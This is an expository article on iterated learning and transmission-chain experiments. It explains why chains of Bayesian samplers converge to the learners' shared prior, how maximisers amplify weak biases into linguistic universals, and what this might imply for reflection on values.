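# Iterated Learning: Why Transmission Chains Converge on the Learners' Priors, and What That Implies for Reflection on Values

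## Transmission chains, priors and the question about values

Iterated learning is the process by which learners infer something, such as a language, from what an earlier learner produced after learning it in the same way. Researchers study it with transmission chains, in which each learner receives what the previous one produced and produces something for the next. The material tends to drift away from where it began and towards whatever the learners find natural or easy. For one idealised kind of learner, a theorem shows that the starting material eventually stops mattering and the learners' own expectations determine how often each outcome appears. A person who keeps revising their values in light of their own earlier conclusions can look like a chain with one member, which raises an awkward question about ethics.

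The experimental work goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described a method he called serial reproduction in a 1932 book. In his chapter on the method, later reprinted as *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), he explains that he had already seen individuals distort prose passages as they recalled them, and that many of the distortions came from the conventions and beliefs of their group. But a rumour or a decorative design gets its final form from many people in turn, so he set out to study how their separate changes combine.

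His best-known material was a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals. A party of warriors in a canoe invites them to make war upriver, and one of them goes. During the fighting, a warrior says that the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

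Even one retelling changes this story a good deal. A transcript from Bartlett's book, available online under the title *War of the Ghosts*, records what one participant recalled after twenty hours. The canoe has become a "boat". In the original, the man who stays behind says that he might be killed and that his relatives do not know where he is; in the retelling, he declines "on the ground of family ties". The ghosts in the original are the hero's own companions, which is the point of the tale. Most oddly, the retelling has a cry go up that the enemy are ghosts, after "some one" (no longer the hero) is injured. The participant kept the black thing and the death, and added friends who gather round the dying man.

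In serial reproduction, one person's altered version becomes the next person's original. Xu and Griffiths (2010) report in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* that when Bartlett passed the tale between English speakers, many supernatural details dropped out or were replaced by things familiar from English culture. Bartlett also did this with pictures. The first participant saw an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks rather like an owl and drew it from memory. Each later participant saw only the previous person's drawing and did the same, and by the end of the chain the drawing had changed from an owl to a cat.

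People also add things that no earlier version contained. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about* describes how Mesoudi and Whiten passed accounts of everyday events, such as a visit to a restaurant, along chains of participants. The starting text listed small actions (he opened the door, he sat down at the table). Participants combined these into larger actions, and eventually into the statement that he went to a restaurant, which was not in the original. The inference is sensible, and every participant could make it independently because they all knew what restaurants are.

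### How a chain experiment works

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) calls the transmission chain a laboratory version of the broken telephone game. The experimenter chooses the first learner's material, called the seed. That learner studies it and produces an output, such as a retelling, a drawing or a set of labels for objects. The experimenter gives this output to the next learner, usually without saying where it came from, and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps, called generations.

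*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes a typical linear chain as one in which information flows only forwards, each participant learns from one predecessor, and the generations never overlap. In a looser alternative, experimenters replace the members of a working group one at a time. A newcomer can then learn from several people at once and influence them in return.

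A single chain proves little, because an owl that turns into a cat might reflect what English people expect of animal drawings, or just one participant's mistake that later participants copied. So experimenters run several chains in parallel and look for changes that recur. *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission*, for example, used ten chains of ten generations each. The first participant in each chain had to learn and reproduce randomly generated sequences over 60 trials, and each later participant received the 60 sequences that the previous one had produced. Nobody told the participants that other people had made them. The researchers treat each chain as a small society whose culture develops separately from the others. Starting with random sequences also ensures that any structure present at the end didn't come from the experimenter.

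Critics of chain experiments have complained that in real culture people ordinarily learn the same thing many times from many different people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* accepts the complaint as "undoubtedly true" and replies that an experiment, like a model, is often useful because it leaves things out. The reply is fair, but chain experiments are still only good evidence about what a certain kind of transmission does, and weaker evidence about how much of actual culture works that way.

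The phrase "iterated learning" comes from a later line of work on the evolution of language. Human languages share features that they logically needn't have, such as compositionality, which means that the parts of an expression correspond to parts of its meaning. A traditional explanation, associated with Noam Chomsky, is that people are born with constraints specific to language. According to *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), the linguist Simon Kirby introduced the iterated learning model in 2001 to study what happens when learners learn from other learners. In the model, a simulated learner receives some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and uses that hypothesis to generate utterances for the next learner.

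In *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) trace the interest in simulations like Kirby's to earlier, foundational work by Hurford. Much of the research that followed focused on the bottleneck, the limit on how much information passes from one learner to the next. A child hears a finite sample of a language that can express indefinitely many things. The child can work out the missing words from a small sample if words are built from reusable parts, but not if every meaning has its own arbitrary word. In the simulations, languages that started out unstructured became compositional after many passes through the bottleneck, although no one had designed them to.

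Such results depended on the particular learning program in the simulation, and there was no general account of which learner biases lead to which languages. Griffiths and Kalish developed one by assuming that learners follow Bayes' rule.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a way to combine what one already expected with what one has just observed. *Model 16*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, illustrates it with a headache that has only three possible causes: dehydration, a brain tumour and indigestion. The causes are the hypotheses, and the headache is the data.

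The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in. The person in the example often gets dehydrated or has indigestion, and brain tumours are rare, so the priors are 0.4 for dehydration, 0.1 for a tumour and 0.5 for indigestion. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Dehydration and tumours usually cause headaches, but indigestion usually doesn't. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the data come in. To calculate it, one multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the posteriors add up to one.

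| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a headache | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydration | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.735 |
| Brain tumour | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.163 |
| Indigestion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.102 |

The headache all but rules out indigestion, which had the highest prior. It does little to separate dehydration from a tumour, since a headache is about equally likely under both, so the difference between their posteriors comes mainly from their priors. If those two priors were swapped, so that the sufferer started with 0.1 on dehydration and 0.4 on a tumour, the same headache and likelihoods would give the tumour a posterior of about 0.70. Two people with different priors can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach very different conclusions.

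Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another. A Bayesian learner's prior expresses this bias. Learning requires inductive bias, so the term is not a criticism. No finite set of data determines a single hypothesis by itself, so a learner without inductive bias could never get from a handful of sentences to a grammar.

A prior also doesn't have to be a belief that the learner can state. *Model 16* says that people need not hold these probabilities consciously, or calculate anything, for Bayes' rule to approximate what they do. Kirby and colleagues describe the biases in a prior as dispositions that may be "innate or acquired". They also report an experiment by Feher and her co-workers on zebra finches, which learn their song from a tutor. The experiment started with a degenerate song, which soon reverted to the normal song of wild finches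 as it passed from tutor to pupil. It makes sense to say that the finches had strong expectations about song, though it would be strange to call those expectations opinions. A prior can come from genes, from upbringing or, in an artificial neural network, from training, and the mathematics is the same in each case.

Memory fits the same scheme. Xu and Griffiths connect Bartlett to Bayes by treating recall as an inference from a noisy trace. In experiments they cite, Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea showed people fish of various widths and asked them to reproduce the widths from memory. The reproductions fell between the width a person had just seen and the average width of the fish in the experiment. This bias is useful because adjusting an unreliable trace towards the average makes recall more accurate overall.

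In a chain, though, the next person takes the shaded width as the stimulus and shades it again. Nobody makes a mistake, given what they have to go on, yet information about the original fish's width is lost along the way. This happens because a predecessor's output is evidence about what the predecessor had in mind, whereas a headache is evidence about the state of one's body. The output bears on the seed only indirectly, through everyone who came before.

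### Markov chains and where they settle

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present state. Transmission chains have this form whenever each learner sees only the previous learner's output. In a chain of drawings, for example, the seventh person works only from the sixth picture. If the first picture was an owl, it can affect the seventh only through what remains of it in the sixth.

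Suppose, using invented numbers, that every drawing is either an owl or a cat. An owl has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a cat in the next drawing, and a cat has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an owl. If a hundred chains all start with an owl, about 70 still show owls after one step, 52 after two, 41 after three and about 25 after ten. The number then stops falling because, with 25 owls and 75 cats, between seven and eight owls turn into cats at each step on average, and the same number of cats turn into owls. If all the chains had started with a cat, the number of owls would have risen to the same 25.

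This split, a quarter owls and three quarters cats, is the stationary distribution, the distribution over states that a further step of the chain leaves unchanged. Saying that a chain "converges" means that the proportion of owls across many chains settles down, or equivalently that the chance of finding an owl in any one chain does. A single chain usually doesn't settle on a final answer, and in this example each one keeps flipping between owl and cat for ever. *Model 16* therefore simulates 10,000 separate chains and averages them.

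The stationary distribution in the example depends only on the two rates of miscopying. Griffiths and Kalish describe the equivalent case with two languages, where the long-run share of each depends on how faithfully learners transmit it relative to the other. The more faithful the copying, the longer the seed's influence lasts. If owls were always copied as owls and cats as cats, it would last for ever. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that a chain enters and never leaves a sink. A chain with several sinks ends up in one of them, with probabilities that depend on where it started. For a long chain to lose the influence of its seed, there has to be some route from every state to every other.

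### Reflection as a chain

Learners in a chain need not be different people. Xu and Griffiths found that their predictions for serial reproduction held within a single participant as well as between participants. But remembering something repeatedly differs from being given one's last attempt as if it were new. *Bartlett revisited* reports a direct comparison using word lists, in which recall of the studied words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list repeatedly but declined markedly when the list passed from person to person. This may be because the person who recalls repeatedly still has some memory of the original list, while later members of a chain have only their predecessor's version.

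A chain could pass on values instead of word lists. Someone reflects on what matters, reaches a view, and starts the next round of reflection from that view, repeating this for a very long time. If the process settles in the same place from quite different starting points, that doesn't by itself show that the reflector has found out something about morality. The hundred chains of owls and cats also settle in the same place from different starting points, and the result reveals the habits of the people drawing but nothing about what the Egyptian scribe drew. Whether the endpoint of reflection tells us about morality or about the mind that did the reflecting depends on whether reflection really has the structure of a transmission chain, on what enters it besides the reflector's earlier conclusions, and on whether the reflector's priors had any connection with moral truth to begin with.

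## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their shared prior

The owls and cats settled at one to three because of two made-up miscopying rates. If the learners are Bayesian, Bayes' rule determines the rates, and we can work out where the chain will settle without a simulation. Griffiths and Kalish (2005) did this in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* and found that the probability of a learner late in the chain holding a given hypothesis is just that hypothesis's prior probability. They called the result surprising. Researchers had been explaining the outcomes of their simulations by the bottleneck and the structure of the languages, but neither appears in this result.

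### The proof

Learner n receives data d from learner n − 1 and combines them with the prior to get the posterior p(h|d). The learner then adopts one hypothesis at random with those probabilities, so a learner who is 80 per cent confident in a hypothesis adopts it 80 per cent of the time. A learner who chooses this way is called a sampler. Finally, learner n produces new data for learner n + 1 by drawing from p(d|h), the probabilities that the adopted hypothesis gives to each possible output.

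For the long run, what matters is the chance that a learner adopts h′ when the previous learner held h. The data that pass between them could take many forms, so one adds up over all of them (Σ_d means "sum over every possible d"):

```
p(h′|h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d|h)
```

Nobody before the previous learner appears in this expression, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain. To show that the prior is its stationary distribution, suppose that the previous learner's hypothesis follows the prior, and check that the next learner's hypothesis does too:

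```
Σ_h p(h′|h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h) p(h)
                 = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d)
                 = Σ_d p(d|h′) p(h′)  =  p(h′)
```

The second line uses the definition of p(d), the overall probability of the data, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. The third line is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by p(d). The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to one.

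We can also see this without algebra. If one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, each possible set of data turns up as often as the next learner expected before seeing any. Some data would raise a Bayesian learner's confidence in a hypothesis and some would lower it, but these changes balance out when weighted by how likely the data are. So the posteriors average out to the prior, and the next generation's hypotheses follow the prior as well.

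So far this only shows that a chain already at the prior stays there. To show that it gets there from somewhere else, Griffiths and Kalish rely on a standard theorem about Markov chains. If every state can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle, it converges to its one stationary distribution from any start. Samplers can't run in a fixed cycle, because a learner always has some chance of adopting the same hypothesis as the previous learner. In their longer 2007 paper, Griffiths and Kalish also argue informally that the chain should converge because the seed is a single piece of information, while the prior influences each new learner.

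The learners' outputs also converge, to the distribution obtained by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from it. This also holds for learners who average the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability, instead of committing to one, because the outputs have the same probabilities either way.

### Why this is Gibbs sampling

Since the 1980s, statisticians have used chains of this form to draw random samples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly, as Bayesian statistics often requires. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods do this by constructing a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the one wanted. The statistician runs the chain until it has settled and treats the states it visits after that as the samples. Gibbs sampling, one of these methods, redraws one variable at a time from its distribution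 given the current values of the others.

A Gibbs sampler can sample from the joint distribution of a hypothesis h and data d, p(d, h) = p(d|h) p(h), by alternating between two draws. It draws h from the posterior given the current d, then draws d from the likelihood given the current h. A chain of Bayesian samplers does the same, since each learner draws h when learning and d when speaking.

The correspondence lets Griffiths and Kalish use what statisticians have already proved about Gibbs samplers, including that the gap between the chain's distribution and its target shrinks geometrically by some standard measures of distance. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a practical use. Once a chain has run for long enough, its hypotheses are draws from the prior, so an experimenter could use a chain to discover a prior that the learners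 can't report.

### Two hypotheses and one signal

A simple example has two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3. Each learner passes on one signal, either "a" or "b". A learner who holds A sends "a" with probability 0.9, and a learner who holds B sends "b" with probability 0.9.

A learner who receives "a" compares 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for A with 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for B, which gives A a posterior of 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. A learner who receives "b" compares 0.07 with 0.27, which gives A a posterior of about 0.206.

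If the previous learner holds B, they send "b" nine times out of ten, so the chance that the next learner adopts A is 0.9 × 0.206 + 0.1 × 0.955, or about 0.281. If the previous learner holds A, the chance that the next one adopts B is 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.794, or about 0.120. As with the owls and cats, the long-run share of A is the rate of moving into A divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 0.281/0.401, or 0.7.

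The speed of convergence depends on the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix (the table of chances of moving between states). With two hypotheses, this eigenvalue is one minus the two switching rates, here 1 − 0.281 − 0.120, or about 0.60. Each generation, the difference between 0.7 and the chance that a learner holds A is multiplied by this number. If the first learner holds B, the chance that a learner holds A goes from 0 to 0.28, then 0.45, then 0.55. If the first learner holds A, it goes from 1 to 0.88, then 0.81, then 0.76. After ten generations the chances are 0.696 and 0.702, so the first learner's hypothesis hardly matters by then.

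As with the drawings, each chain keeps switching between A and B, and only the frequencies settle. Every learner starts out thinking A is more likely, yet in the long run 30 per cent of them hold B.

With three signals per generation instead of one, each learner has a much better idea of what the previous one thought. Repeating the calculation with three and ten signals gives the following results.

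| Signals per generation | Chance of B to A | Chance of A to B | Long-run share of A | Factor per generation | Generations to get from B to within 0.01 of the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.120 | 0.7 | 0.599 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.034 | 0.7 | 0.887 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.7 | 0.998 | about 1,950 |

The extra signals make both kinds of switch rarer in the same proportion, so the chain converges more slowly but to the same endpoint. Someone who ran both chains for twenty generations would conclude that the seed is irrelevant with one signal and nearly all-important with ten, although both chains are converging to the same distribution.

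Griffiths and Kalish checked the theorem on a bigger case in 2005. They gave simulated learners 260 possible languages, each of which mapped four meanings to four utterances. Four of the languages were compositional, and the other 256 were holistic, meaning they assigned a whole utterance to each meaning with no required pattern. The prior gave half the probability to the compositional group, so each compositional language was 64 times as probable as each holistic one.

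They ran the chain with one, three and ten examples passing between generations. Over 10,000 generations, the frequency of each language matched the prior in all three cases. With ten examples, though, a single compositional language could dominate for hundreds of generations at a time. When they set the total prior probability of the compositional languages to only 0.01, those languages did not emerge.

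This is a problem for the idea that the bottleneck creates compositionality. In these simulations, a tighter bottleneck made compositional languages more stable relative to holistic ones when the prior favoured them, but it had no effect on how common they were in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish tentatively suggest that, to the extent that the theorem covers the earlier simulations, their learning programs had a hidden prior in favour of compositional languages. The suggestion is tentative because most of those programs have no clean Bayesian interpretation. Many of the earlier simulations also ended when the language stopped changing, which shouldn't happen in a chain that can always move to another state.

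### How long the seed's influence lasts

Besides noise, uninformative data can also make a chain lose its seed. In another example from the 2007 paper, learners choose between two languages that differ in which objects a speaker would call "gavagai". The learner sees one object and hears whether the speaker uses the word. If the two languages agree about that object, the learner has no evidence either way and draws a language straight from the prior, which in effect restarts the chain. When the languages agree on half of the objects that come up, this happens to half of the learners, so the influence of the first language at least halves every generation, even if speakers almost never make mistakes.

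For quantities that vary continuously, Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information Transmitted*, derive an exact rate. Each of their learners sees m observations from a normal distribution and estimates its mean, as someone might estimate the typical value of an acoustic feature of a vowel. The expected distance from the prior mean shrinks at each generation by the factor

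```
c = 1 / (1 + σ_X² / (m σ_0²))
```

where σ_X² is the variance of single observations and σ_0² is the variance of the prior. If these two variances are equal, c is m/(m + 1), which is 0.5 with one observation, 0.8 with four and about 0.98 with forty. A narrower prior makes c smaller, so learners with strong expectations pull the chain towards them faster.

They then tested the prediction about speed on people. Participants learned how the position of a mark on a vertical slider depended on the length of a bar, and each person's test answers became the training examples for the next. The first person in each chain learned a falling line, where longer bars went with lower marks. Earlier experiments had shown that people expect rising lines, so the researchers counted how many generations the line took to flip.

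When each person saw four training examples, all five chains flipped, taking between one and ten generations. When each person saw forty, only two of the five chains had flipped by the eleventh generation. The result was the same whether the forty were all different or were four examples shown ten times each. Five chains per condition is few, but the difference is large and in the predicted direction. But the researchers stopped each chain as soon as it flipped, so the experiment measures how quickly chains first arrive at a rising line and can't show how often they would have left it again. The flips were also sudden, whereas the slope drifts gradually in the simple model. The researchers think people's real prior has several separate peaks.

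Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2014), in *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor*, show that a chain of languages need not take an enormous time to lose the influence of its seed, even though a language has many features. They model a language either as n binary parameters (such as whether verbs come before or after their objects) or as a ranking of n constraints, and find that convergence takes on the order of n log n generations. Twenty binary parameters allow more than a million languages, but 20 log 20 is only about 60. These figures leave out a constant multiplier, so they don't predict how many years convergence takes.

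A simplified case shows how a figure like n log n can arise. Suppose each generation picks one of n parameters at random, redraws it from the prior, and copies the others perfectly. The seed's influence lasts until the chain has redrawn every parameter at least once. This takes roughly n log n generations, because towards the end most redraws hit parameters that the chain has already redrawn.

Rafferty and her colleagues wanted to know whether languages resemble each other because of how people learn or because they descend from a common ancestor. Ancestry can't be the explanation if there has been enough time for convergence. They found that convergence generally takes longer as the model becomes more realistic, so the n log n figure probably underestimates how long real languages take to stop reflecting their ancestors. Any chain may likewise still depend on its starting point after a dozen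 steps, even if it would eventually converge.

### What the theorem needs

The full result depends on six conditions:

- All learners have the same prior.
- They sample from their posteriors. (Learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis generally end up somewhere else.)
- The likelihood they use matches how the previous learner really produces data.
- The way they learn and produce data stays the same down the chain, including how much data each one passes on.
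- There is a route, perhaps through several generations, from every hypothesis to every other.
- After the seed, no outside evidence about the hypotheses comes in.

Griffiths and Kalish defend sampling partly on psychological grounds, even though a learner who wants to be right would choose the most probable hypothesis. In many learning experiments, people match probabilities, which means they choose an option about as often as it turns out to be correct.

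The condition that learners receive no outside evidence rules out only input that favours one hypothesis over another. In the 2005 model, each learner gets fresh objects or events from the world to talk about, but these don't affect the endpoint because which events happen doesn't depend on which language is right. A chain that receives evidence favouring one hypothesis needs a separate analysis.

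The requirement for a route between hypotheses fails when the chain has more than one sink. In the example with A and B, if the signals are perfectly reliable, a learner who hears "b" knows that the previous learner held B and adopts it, as does everyone after them. The second eigenvalue is then 1, so the distance from 0.7 never shrinks. The algebra of the proof still holds, since a large collection of chains that started with 70 per cent on A would stay at 70 per cent. But a collection that started at 20 per cent would also stay at 20, and the same is true of any other figure, because each chain keeps the hypothesis it began with.

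A sink can also be a group of hypotheses. Suppose four languages have priors of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first two share no possible utterances with the last two. The seed determines which pair a chain stays in, and within that pair the chain settles in proportion to the priors. In the first pair, that means five sevenths on the first language and two sevenths on the second.

In practice, a sink can be hard to tell from a very slow chain. If the signals for A and B are correct 99.9 per cent of the time, the chain can still move between the two hypotheses, so the theorem applies. But the seed's influence takes about 145 generations to halve, and most experiments are far shorter.

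Increasing the amount of data along the chain can preserve part of the seed's influence for ever, even with no sinks. Suppose learners are estimating the mean of a normal distribution, the prior variance equals the noise variance, and the first learner sees one observation, the second four, the third nine, and so on through the square numbers. Each learner still pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, but the pulls weaken so quickly that about 27 per cent of the seed's original distance from that mean survives however long the chain runs. If every learner sees a hundred times as many observations, about 98 per cent survives. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves a similar result for learners who fit linear relationships, giving a schedule of sample sizes that, with high probability, keeps later learners' expected estimates as close as one likes to the first learner's mean.

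The prior is still stationary at every step of such a chain. The chain just never reaches it.

### Losing the seed and ending at the prior

The claim that the seed eventually stops mattering requires quite different assumptions from the claim that the chain's endpoint equals the learners' prior, though people often conflate the two.

In a chain with a finite number of possible states, the seed eventually stops mattering if the rule for getting from one state to the next stays the same, every state can lead to every other, and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle. If everyone adopted the opposite of the opinion they heard, for example, the chain would alternate forever, and one could work out the first opinion from the latest by counting the steps. Nobody in the chain has to be Bayesian or have a coherent prior. The example of the owls and cats lost its seed without any assumption about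 how people draw from memory.

The chain ends at the prior only if the learners also share that prior, combine it correctly with the data, and sample from the result. In the worked example, they combine it incorrectly if the priors stay at 0.7 and 0.3 and they still believe that signals are correct 90 per cent of the time, but the signals are correct only 60 per cent of the time. The learners then trust the signals too much. The chance of moving from B to A rises to about 0.505 and the chance of moving from A to B to about 0.345, so the probability of A settles at about 0.59 instead of 0.7.

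In this chain, the seed's influence shrinks by a factor of about 0.15 each generation, instead of 0.60 as in the original. Chains that began at A and B would agree almost perfectly after three or four generations. An experimenter who took their common endpoint for the learners' prior would report 0.59 instead of the true 0.7.

For reflection on values, the claim about the seed is therefore easier to establish than the claim about the prior. If someone revises their views by a fixed rule, with no new evidence and no view they can never leave, their initial views will eventually stop mattering, whether or not they reason like a Bayesian. Their endpoint would then depend on the rule. To call that endpoint their prior, one would also need to show that the rule amounts to sampling from a posterior and that they correctly understand how they reached their earlier conclusions. Someone who overestimates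 the reliability of their past judgements would fail that test, as did the learners who trusted the signals too much.

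## Learners that pick the best hypothesis, and groups with different priors

Samplers sometimes reject the hypothesis they consider most probable. Maximisers always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which gives them the best chance of picking the one that produced the data. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed chains of maximisers and found that the prior alone no longer determines where the chains end up.

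### What maximisers do to a prior

In the earlier example, hypotheses A and B have priors of 0.7 and 0.3, and each learner receives one signal that is right nine times in ten. A learner who receives "b" has a posterior of about 0.79 for B, so a sampler adopts B about 79 per cent of the time. A maximiser always adopts B after "b" and A after "a", so the prior has no effect on its choices here. The chance of switching is therefore 0.1 in each direction, and the share of A settles at 0.5, even though every learner gives A a prior of 0.7.

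If we raise the prior for A to 0.95, A has a posterior of about 0.68 even after a "b", so a maximiser adopts A whatever the signal. From then on every learner holds A, even though they all give B a prior probability of 5 per cent.

The outcome changes when the learners' prior for A is 0.9, which equals the reliability of the signal. Every prior between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to an even split, and every prior above 0.9 leads to A alone. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. Here, one "b" is enough to make a learner reject A if its prior for A is 0.7, but not if it is 0.95.

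The number of signals now affects the endpoint as well as the speed. With two signals, an "a" and a "b" cancel out and the prior breaks the tie in favour of A, so a maximiser adopts B only after two "b"s. A learner who holds B sends two "b"s with probability 0.81, so the chance of moving from B to A is 0.19. A learner who holds A sends two "b"s with probability 0.01, which is the chance of moving from A to B. A's long-run share is therefore 0.95. A third signal makes ties impossible, and for a prior of 0.7 the share of A drops back to 0.5.

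| Prior for A | Samplers, any number of signals | Maximisers, one signal | Maximisers, two signals | Maximisers, three signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.996 |

The same thing happens with three hypotheses. In *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009) gave maximisers priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When each learner saw one observation, the chain spent a third of its time on each hypothesis. When each learner saw two, the shares were about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

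Maximisers exaggerate the prior because some data don't distinguish between the hypotheses. In the "gavagai" example, half the objects give the learner no evidence about which language the speaker has. A sampler who sees one of these objects draws a language from the prior, but a maximiser always picks the favoured language, however slight the preference. If speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the formula that Griffiths and Kalish derive implies that, in the long run, maximisers hold the favoured language about 95 per cent of the time, for any prior on it between 0.5 and 0.95.

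Real learners may fall somewhere between the two rules. Suppose learners in the one-signal example square their posteriors, rescale them to add up to one, and then sample. They pick the best hypothesis more often than they would by sampling from the original posteriors, but not always, and the probability of A settles at 0.62.

### The link to expectation-maximisation

Samplers correspond to Gibbs sampling. For maximisers, Griffiths and Kalish found a counterpart in expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. For example, a statistician may know the positions of clustered points but not which cluster each belongs to. EM starts with a guess about the clusters, calculates the probability that each point belongs to each cluster, moves the clusters to best fit those probabilities, and repeats. A variant called stochastic EM uses the probabilities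 to assign each point to a cluster at random, then fits the clusters to that assignment.

In a transmission chain, the data passed between learners correspond to the missing cluster memberships. The previous learner's hypothesis generates random data, and the next learner picks the most probable hypothesis given those data and the prior. But the statistician also observes the positions of the points, which stay the same in every round and constrain the answer. The chain has no such fixed observations, so the best answer is the peak of the prior. Results on stochastic EM therefore suggest that maximisers will end up scattered around the hypothesis they consider most probable at the outset.

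This is accurate for learners who estimate the mean of a normal distribution. If each one adopts the single best estimate, the estimates centre on the prior mean, and their long-run variance is

```
σ_0² / (2 + σ_X² / (m σ_0²))
```

where, as before, σ_0² is the variance of the prior, σ_X² is the variance of single observations and m is the number of observations. Samplers would reproduce the full prior variance, but maximisers never get above half of it. If the two variances are equal, they reach a third of it with one observation and 0.44 of it with four.

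The link is a much rougher guide for a list of separate hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish say that statisticians had no explicit results about the long-run behaviour of stochastic EM in that case. In the chain where A has a prior of 0.7, only half the learners end up with A, so the chain isn't centred on the peak of the prior.

### Weak biases and near-universal languages

Linguistic universals are features that all or nearly all languages share. In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) used the Bayesian framework to show how transmission can turn a weak bias into a strong universal. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths worked through an example in which a language puts each of four meanings into one of four classes. The meanings could be four verbs, for instance, and the classes four ways of forming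 the past tense. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class.

Each learner sees some examples of meanings paired with classes, 5 per cent of which are wrong, and adopts the most probable language. It then produces the same number of examples for the next learner, using randomly chosen meanings.

The prior slightly favours languages whose meanings behave alike. The first meaning is equally likely to be in any class. The second has a probability of 11/41 of being in the same class as the first, and 10/41 of being in each of the others. If the first two match, the third joins them with probability 12/42, and if all three match, the fourth joins them with probability 13/43. Any one fully regular language, which puts all four meanings in the same class, is therefore only 1.7 times as probable as any one language that puts them all in different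 classes. Because so few languages are fully regular, their combined prior probability is 2.3 per cent.

Adding up the probabilities that Dowman and colleagues report for individual languages gives the following shares.

| Type of language | Number of languages | Share of the prior | Ten examples | Six examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four meanings alike | 4 | 2.3% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
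| Three alike, one different | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Two pairs | 36 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0 |
| One pair, two others different | 144 | 53% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| All different | 24 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0 |

Samplers with this prior would speak a fully regular language 2.3 per cent of the time, whatever the number of examples. Maximisers do so most of the time, and more often as the bottleneck tightens. The bottleneck therefore affects regularity, as it did in the earlier simulations, an effect that convergence to the prior had made hard to explain. A learner who sees three examples has to guess the class of at least one meaning, and maximisers all guess the same way. An irregular form survives only if the next learner sees it.

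Common words should therefore be able to stay irregular for longer. Dowman and colleagues tested this with eight meanings, some of which came up more often than others, and the more frequent ones were irregular more often. The ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses, which fits this pattern.

The bias can be even weaker. In *Simulating Language 8*, a lecture on the model, Kirby compares a prior that makes a fully regular language 24 times as probable as a fully irregular one with a prior that makes it only about 1.16 times as probable. He concludes that the strength of the universal doesn't depend on the strength of the preference. But some preference is necessary. When Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior probability, no language became more common than the others.

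### What universals say about innateness

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition take universals as evidence of strong innate constraints on which languages people can learn. The theorem about samplers seems to support this view. If the frequencies of languages match the learners' prior, then when nearly every language has a feature, the prior must give nearly all its probability to languages with that feature. Studying the world's languages would then be a direct way to study the learner's mind.

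On the rival reading, people have only a slight preference for regular or compositional languages, which many generations of transmission amplify. This would explain why a feature can be almost universal even though individual learners show little sign of strongly preferring it. Both readings predict the same languages, so we can't decide between them by surveying languages. They differ in how learners choose a language from their posterior.

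There are arguments for both rules. People often match probabilities in learning experiments, as samplers do. But a child who wants to speak like everyone else does best by maximising, and Griffiths and Kalish point out that many of the learning programs in the earlier simulations amount to maximisers. Kirby leaves the question open in his lecture.

Even a strong prior wouldn't show that people have innate constraints specific to language. Griffiths and Kalish stress that the prior could also reflect limits on working memory, knowledge from other domains or general habits of learning.

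Evolution provides a further argument against strong constraints on learning. If a weak bias and a strong one produce the same languages, natural selection cannot favor one over the other. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* concludes that transmission can shield the strength of a bias from selection, which lets the genes behind it drift. In a 2011 review, *Learning bias, cultural evolution of language, and the biological evolution of the language faculty*, Kenny Smith reports that strong constraints are unlikely to evolve in models where genes and culture evolve together. But the argument assumes that transmission amplifies weak biases. In a chain of samplers, any change in the prior changes the languages, so selection could act on it.

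### Learners with several teachers

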